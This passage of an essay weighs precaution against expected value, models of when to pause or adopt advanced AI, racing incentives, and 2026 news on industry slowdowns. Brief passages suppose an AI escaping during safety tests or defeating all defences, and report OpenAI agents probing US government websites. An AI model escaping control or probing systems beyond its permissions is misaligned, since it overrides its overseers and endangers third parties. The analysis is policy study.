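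To use the test, a government first decides what harm to prevent, then chooses the weakest standard of evidence that avoids contradictory advice. Suppose it wants to prevent the 100-unit catastrophe and starts by counting any imaginable cause. The policy fails the test, because someone can imagine that the policy itself will cause the catastrophe. The government can then require a mechanism with some scientific support. If the original danger has such support and the policy's side effect doesn't, the government can apply the principle and adopt the policy without contradiction. If a second policy would give the same protection for half the cost, the government should choose that one.

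This answers Manson well because it stops people from demanding evidence for one danger while accepting mere imagination for the other. It answers Sunstein less completely. If the policy's side effect has as much scientific support as the original danger, the evidence condition won't separate them, and the government has to find another remedy or compare the sizes of the risks. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener, 2020) recommends making such comparisons openly and looking for "risk-superior moves", which lower the overall risk instead of exchanging one danger for another.

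Efficiency also doesn't ensure that a precaution is worth its cost. If the cheapest way to halve the risk cost 50 units, it would still be the efficient choice, although halving even a 10% risk of losing 100 units has an expected value of only 5 units. A government using Steel's approach would have to rule out such a precaution through its choice of safety target, or by treating the 50-unit cost as a harm in its own right.

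### Sunstein's principle for catastrophes

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues that precautions against the worst cases make sense when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Politicians may delay without justification when the costs are immediate and the benefits are far in the future. And in some cases nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, which economists call Knightian uncertainty.

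Only the last reason really departs from expected value. The other two are reasons to expect governments to apply it badly, and a precautionary principle could help correct those mistakes. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but he notes that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then support eliminating them anyway.

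Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) observe in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* that many philosophers deny that a single overarching precautionary principle exists, but that a growing number defend one for possible catastrophes. Limiting the principle to catastrophes removes most of its trivial uses but not the paralysis problem, since the remedy for one catastrophe can still increase the risk of another.

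### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The arguments so far assume that the possible loss is finite. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that expected value can fail even when analysts have a probability distribution. His "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which people would give up an unlimited amount today to secure one more unit of consumption in a threatened future. Under these conditions, the expected loss can also become unlimited.

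The result depends on how quickly the probability of a disaster falls as the disaster gets worse. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, extreme outcomes quickly become so improbable that they hardly affect the average. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls much more slowly.

Weitzman expected fat tails because people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited evidence. If someone knows the average and spread of a bell curve, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above the average is about one in 3.5 million. If they have estimated both from only five observations, with no other information, the chance is about one in 190. The chance is higher because the true spread may be much wider than the observations suggest. Weitzman thought the same problem applied to climate change, because the climate has never warmed this quickly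 while scientists were measuring it. He very roughly estimated a 5% chance that eventual warming would exceed 10°C and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C.

Fat tails produce an unlimited expected loss only if the harm also grows fast enough. Suppose the utility of consumption is −1 ÷ c, where c is consumption as a share of today's level. Today's utility is −1. If consumption falls to a tenth, utility falls to −10, which is a loss of 9, and each further tenfold fall makes the loss about ten times larger. The table gives an invented thin tail and an invented fat one:

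| Consumption falls to | Loss of utility | Probability, thin tail | Added expected loss | Probability, fat tail | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 9 | 1% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.09 |
| One-hundredth | 99 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.125% | 0.12 |
| One-thousandth | 999 | 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.037% | 0.37 |
| One ten-thousandth | 9,999 | 0.000001% | 0.0001 | 0.016% | 1.6 |

With the thin tail, each further row adds less and the total never exceeds about 0.1, while the fat tail's rows soon add more and more, so its total has no limit. The chance of any collapse in the fat-tailed case is about 1.2%, and almost all of the expected loss comes from outcomes far less likely than that.

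The theorem therefore requires a fat tail, a loss of utility that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and no floor on how far consumption can fall. In the example, the fat-tailed expected loss is about 1 with a floor at one-thousandth of today's consumption, and about 4.6 with a floor at one ten-thousandth. Weitzman concluded that the results of cost-benefit analysis may depend mainly on how the analyst treats the worst outcomes, about which there is the least evidence. He did not conclude that people should give up everything to prevent climate change.

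#### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered cost-benefit models of climate change, answered in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only if the distribution has a fat tail and people are extremely averse to very low consumption. Such aversion implies that society would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of consumption falling to zero. But people accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits, and governments spend modest sums on guarding against asteroids. Nordhaus also thought that people might learn about a severe climate threat in time to change course.

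Ordinary behaviour is limited evidence about how bad a global catastrophe would be, just as low spending on asteroids doesn't prove that governments spend enough. But the point about utility is strong. Robert Pindyck, co-author of *Averting Catastrophes*, argued in 2011 that it makes little sense for an extra dollar to become infinitely valuable as people get poorer, and that limiting its value removes the infinite result. Jones, Shulman and Thornley similarly avoid the problem by giving each death a finite value, which limits the total loss however fat the tail is.

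The theorem would also be a poor argument for precaution even if its assumptions were true. If a policy halved every probability in the fat-tailed column, the expected loss would be infinite with or without the policy, so expected value couldn't rank the two options. A government could still prefer the policy because it makes every disaster less likely, but that reasoning wouldn't help with a policy that made some disasters less likely and others more likely.

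### When the advice differs

The policy in this example costs 1 unit, halves the risk of losing 100 units, and breaks even when the initial risk is 2%. The last column uses a strict rule that requires action against any plausible catastrophe.

| What the government knows about the risk | Expected value | Worst-probability rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 5% and 10% | Act | Act | Act |
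| Exactly 1% | Do not act | Do not act | Act |
| Between 0.01% and 1% | Do not act | Do not act | Act |
| Between 0.01% and 10% | Depends on the average | Act | Act |
| Between 0.01% and 10%, and the policy may plausibly add up to six points | Depends on the averages | Do not act | Forbids both options |

In the first three rows, the worst-probability rule gives the same advice as expected value, because the whole range of probabilities lies on one side of the break-even probability. The strict rule gives different advice when the risk is exactly 1%, but that advice is hard to defend. The government would be paying 1 unit for a reduction in risk worth 0.5, and it couldn't justify the waste by citing poor evidence.

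The fourth row is the best case for a separate precautionary rule. The evidence does not determine the average, and the government has no reason to think the policy is dangerous. Acting by mistake would lose at most about 1 unit, while mistakenly doing nothing could lose 4 in expectation. Choosing the policy seems reasonable, though someone who gives most of their credence to the lower end of the range could reasonably refuse. In the fifth row, the policy's own danger is as uncertain as the one it is meant to prevent, and a government that looked only at worst cases would ignore any evidence it had about which danger was larger.

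Precaution can also be useful as a standing rule for officials, even if expected value is the right standard in theory. Toxicologists often set a limit for people by dividing the highest dose that seems safe in animals by 100, without waiting to learn exactly how much more sensitive people are. Such a default is quick to apply and harder for a company with a stake in the result to dispute than a fresh estimate for each case, and regulators can relax it when better evidence arrives. It works well where an overly strict limit does little harm. A default against developing vaccines or asteroid defences could lead to many deaths, so officials would need to compare the risks of developing them with the risks of going without before adopting it.

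## When prevention has its own costs and risks, should one act now or wait?

The break-even formula compares acting with never acting, but a government can often act later, when it knows more. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until new information arrives. It matters when one choice is hard to undo and the information could change which choice is best.

People use irreversibility to argue for opposite conclusions. Extinction is permanent, which seems to favour acting early. But we also can't recover money already spent or the years of benefits lost by holding back a useful technology, which seems to favour waiting until the danger is clearer.

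### When is it worth waiting for a warning?

The earlier example of a study showed that a government can gain by waiting for information before it pays for a programme. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If it is real, it will cause a loss of 100 units unless the government pays 6 units for a measure that completely prevents the loss.

If scientists will find out next year whether the danger is real, waiting has an expected cost of 0.6 units instead of 6, so the option to wait is worth 5.4 units.

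This assumes that the danger can't strike before the warning. If a real danger has a chance q of striking first, the expected cost of waiting is:

10% × (q × 100 + (1 − q) × 6)

The choice also depends on how much of the measure's cost the government can recover. If it could get back 5 of the 6 units after learning that the danger wasn't real, for example by selling equipment, the expected cost of acting now would be only 1.5 units.

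| Chance that a real danger strikes before the warning | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of acting now, nothing recoverable | Cost of acting now, 5 units recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5.3 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 6 | 1.5 |

Taking the irreversible measure now is better than waiting only if q is above about 57%, but taking the mostly reversible one now is better than waiting if q is above about 10%. The same danger can therefore justify taking a reversible step now and postponing an irreversible one.

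Warnings that scientists miss or officials ignore are as useless as those that come too late, so q has to include them. For asteroid 2024 YR4, q was close to zero because astronomers had almost eight years to refine the orbit. Nobody can say that q is close to zero for a new pathogen or a very capable AI system.

### Jones on growth and extinction

With AI, the main drawback of holding back may be the benefits people would lose. Before he modeled safety spending, Jones (2024) asked in *The AI Dilemma* how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. The figures below come from his 2023 working paper.

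In the simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. Survivors keep their higher consumption permanently. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as:

δ × v(c) < g

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000. If AI produces 10% growth at a 1% annual risk, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should continue. At a 2% risk, the expected loss is 12%, and they should stop immediately. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

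As people get richer, v(c) rises, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less. How fast it rises depends on γ, the curvature of utility. If γ is 1, doubling consumption always adds the same amount of utility. At a 1% annual risk, people should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

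The results differ so much because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With Jones's numbers, γ at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, a year of life has a utility of 7 − 1 ÷ c, where c is consumption. That is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better.

In a more detailed version of the model, people face the extinction risk once, when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

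| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives have such a large effect because their value isn't subject to the ceiling that limits the value of higher income. Each extra dollar matters less as a person gets richer, but a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

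With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, Jones finds that giving the future more weight through a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend life, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if it does. It rises in the second case because the model also counts the extra years future generations would live. The model assumes that people who refuse the AI will never find another way to lower the death rate.

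All these limits apply only if the alternative to adopting AI now is never adopting it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. With his inputs of γ at 2, 10% growth and a halved death rate, a 20% risk is acceptable if the only alternative is to give up AI forever. But waiting ten years would be better than adopting it immediately if the delay brought the risk below about 17%.

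Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to include pauses in the forum post *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. With the error corrected, pausing was the better choice in some cases.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Delay can make the operation safer, but the patient may die first. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing.

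He counts only people who are already alive. Suppose they have an average of 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy compared with never launching it, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

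Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. The table shows the best delay if safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Risk if launched now | Counting years of life equally | With a 3% annual discount rate | With the discount rate, and life twice as good afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
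| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years |

In the 20% row, for example, waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that would have had an 80% chance of success. That loss is also about two points, so it roughly cancels the gain. When years of life count equally, launching is best under Bostrom's formula once the risk has fallen to about 19%.

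The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for a short delay. Bostrom gets it by assuming that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, which would mean 200 million deaths a year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's people. At that rate, the best policy under the formula is to wait until the risk is about 6%. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, but the best delay from a starting risk of 20% would still be several years instead of eight months.

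The result also depends on the assumption that success would add 1,360 years of life. If it added 20 instead, the best delay in the same case would be about 11 years, even at Bostrom's higher death rate.

People would also want different delays. Bostrom notes that old and sick people have more reason to prefer an early launch than young and comfortable people, who have less to lose by waiting.

#### Pausing when the system exists

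In Bostrom's more detailed model, it is best to pause for months or a few years after developers have built the system but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system instead of guessing how it might behave, so he expects safety to improve much faster at that stage. In some cases, he finds it best to speed up development to leave more time for this work.

Bostrom also adds safety tests, which more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which a fixed launch date would not allow. As Bostrom says, this is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. His proposal is most convincing if testing a finished system is safe. If the system could escape or cause serious harm during the tests, some of the danger would come before the pause.

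#### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent. A commenter on the paper objects that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and expects people to quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replies that he doesn't think a view that counts only existing people is the whole truth, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

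Counting future generations would change the answer. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be the best choice if it lowers existential risk. Suppose humanity could last a billion years at a constant level of value. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million of that value, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by more than about a millionth of a percentage point.

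Delay has another cost on this view, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this background risk against the risk from AI. If the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, for example, waiting another year is worthwhile if it increases the chance of a safe launch by more than 0.1% in relative terms. Lowering the AI risk from 10% to 9.8% would be enough. Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

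### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a technology that people can adopt one sector at a time. Its productivity grows faster than the old technology's, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. After a disaster, some sectors can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

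The longer people watch a technology without seeing a disaster, the less likely one becomes. In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. The chance that a disaster will ever happen falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. Society should therefore begin using the technology in the least dangerous sectors and add others as it becomes more confident.

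In this example, the best pace of adoption is very slow. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies more caution because it also makes a disaster worse. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them.

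This conflicts with Bostrom's results mainly because the models differ in who loses from waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman model a household that lives forever and gets the benefits a little later, whereas in Bostrom's model people who die during the delay never get them. Their deaths are irreversible too, so the principle of avoiding irreversible losses doesn't settle which side is right.

The model also fits damage that society survives better than it fits extinction, because nobody could switch back to an old technology after extinction. Twenty years without a disaster would be weaker evidence of safety if the AI systems in use at the end were far more capable than those at the beginning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology, though they accept that early use could teach people more or increase the danger.

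They also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. A tax on its use could slow them down. Alternatively, a government could allow it in low-risk sectors and prohibit it in the most dangerous ones until there is better evidence of safety.

In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, the economist Joshua Gans argues for small experiments rather than a pause, so that people can find harms early enough to limit them. Gans (2024) also recommends making AI adoption easier to reverse. In the two-period example, this would increase the share of the cost that people can recover. It would help most where people keep control of a harmful system long enough to switch it off.

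### How restrictions can increase the danger

A restriction may create new dangers without removing the original one. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen with an AI pause. Development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computer hardware could keep improving, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when the pause ends. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to accept one later, when it would be more useful. Enforcing a worldwide ban could also require a dangerous concentration of power, and the ban might become permanent.

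Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these risks are, and they apply much less to some kinds of pause than to others. If the leading developer uses a few months of its lead for safety work, the pause needs no enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more of these risks.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, because such limits are hard to enforce and would concentrate power. If everyone relied on the same few models, one flaw could also affect everyone at once. They recommend resilience instead, which means strengthening society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. Their suggestions include better incident reporting, whistleblower protection, more technical expertise in government and stronger defences against cyberattacks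 and biological threats.

Many of these policies are worth having at any level of existential risk. If better computer security saves a hospital more in losses from ordinary cyberattacks than it costs, it is worth buying even when the probability of catastrophe is zero, so supporters don't have to settle whether the risk from AI is 10% or one in a million.

Resilience helps less against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to recover. It can still stop a smaller attack from growing into one, but it would do little against an AI system that could defeat all the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a system unlikely, so their preference for resilience relies partly on the same disputed judgement about AI that they want policy to avoid relying on.

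### Is cheap preparation enough?

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse expect faster AI development than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but they also recommend measures that governments could start now. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Institutions would then have to make decisions far faster than they are used to.

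They illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis. At ten times the speed, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, building AI tools that help people make decisions, and removing rules that needlessly stop governments from using advanced AI. They also want work to begin on the legal rights of digital beings and on property claims in space. Some agreements, such as those to share power after AI surpasses people, may be possible only while nobody knows who will end up with the most power.

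Many of these steps create option value. A government that has already hired experts and drafted rules can act quickly if the danger becomes clear, and loses little if it doesn't. Spreading chip production across countries, another of these steps, would cost much more than drafting rules.

Measures that involve only a small loss can be worthwhile and still leave most of the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units. Preparation causes a loss of 0.02 units and removes 5% of the risk. A strict limit on development causes a loss of 5 units and removes half of the remaining risk.

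| Initial risk | Benefit of preparation (cost 0.02) | Risk that remains | Further benefit of the strict limit (cost 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.95% | 0.475 |
| 20% | 1 | 19% | 9.5 |

Preparation passes the test at both levels of risk, so people who disagree about AI can support it together. But if the risk is 20%, a government that only prepares leaves a 19% chance of catastrophe and forgoes the strict limit, which would be worth almost twice its cost. The limit breaks even at an initial risk of about 10.5%, and agreeing on preparation doesn't help anyone decide whether the actual risk is above that.

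### Why developers may race despite a shared risk

Even a developer who believes that AI could kill everyone may keep building it. Suppose two companies are competing for a prize worth 100 units, and the winner's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each company D. If one company expects its rival to go ahead whatever happens, it can compare:

- Holding back: no prize, and an expected loss of 0.2 × D.
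- Racing: a 50% chance of the prize if all goes well, worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, and the same expected loss of 0.2 × D.

Racing is better by 40 units whatever the value of D. The company faces the same danger either way, so a worse catastrophe wouldn't give it a reason to stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds this effect in a more general model where companies or countries choose when to deploy. In what the paper calls the "suicide region", they deploy even though the expected value is negative. A larger catastrophe widens this region because it lowers the value of deployment without weakening the incentive to be first. The paper also predicts that smaller disasters would not stop the race.

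In the two-company example, the result depends on the danger staying the same when one company drops out. If a second competitor raises the risk from 20% to 25%, because both companies then spend less time on safety, racing adds 0.05 × D to the expected loss. The expected value of the prize falls to 37.5, so the company should hold back if D is more than 750. It may also have reason to stop if its rival would stop too. Tan cites a study in which Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint could be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeded the advantage of being first. Their model covers the choice before a race begins, while Tan's assumes the race is already under way.

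Tan proposes sharing the prize and making developers liable for the damage they cause. If each company in the example got half the prize no matter who won, neither would gain by racing. Liability is harder to apply to extinction, since nobody could collect the money afterwards. Tan replies that it would still deter unsafe deployment, because the same failures can cause smaller disasters. But his model requires a penalty equal to the losses of both competitors, which could be far more than a company can pay.

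Safety improvements can also lead competing developers to take more risks. Binder warns that selfish developers may accept more danger than would be best for humanity, so giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. A developer who would otherwise have waited might launch because a new technique makes launching less dangerous.

### The dispute over pace in 2026

In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies said AI development needed to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman agreed and promised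 to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had voluntarily held back a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

President Trump rejected the call for restraint. Axios reported in September that he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and the Associated Press later quoted his promise never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that expects its rivals to ignore it still has the same reason to race.

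The first of Amodei's steps is the easiest for a company to take alone. Evaluators cost little compared with a pause, and their findings can help the company and others decide whether a pause is necessary. Coordinating the pace of development is harder because it requires rivals to agree.

By 25 September, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models without waiting for its rivals, and it said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the decision to incidents in which the company's agents had probed American government websites. This is some evidence against Tan's prediction that smaller incidents won't deter developers. But OpenAI was responding to failures of its own systems, which could expose it to lawsuits and regulation, and its pause didn't require any competitor to stop.

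Governments have taken a first step towards international coordination. On 25 September the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold further talks on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November. The channel could help each government learn about a danger before deciding whether to ask the other to stop development, though it doesn't slow development itself.
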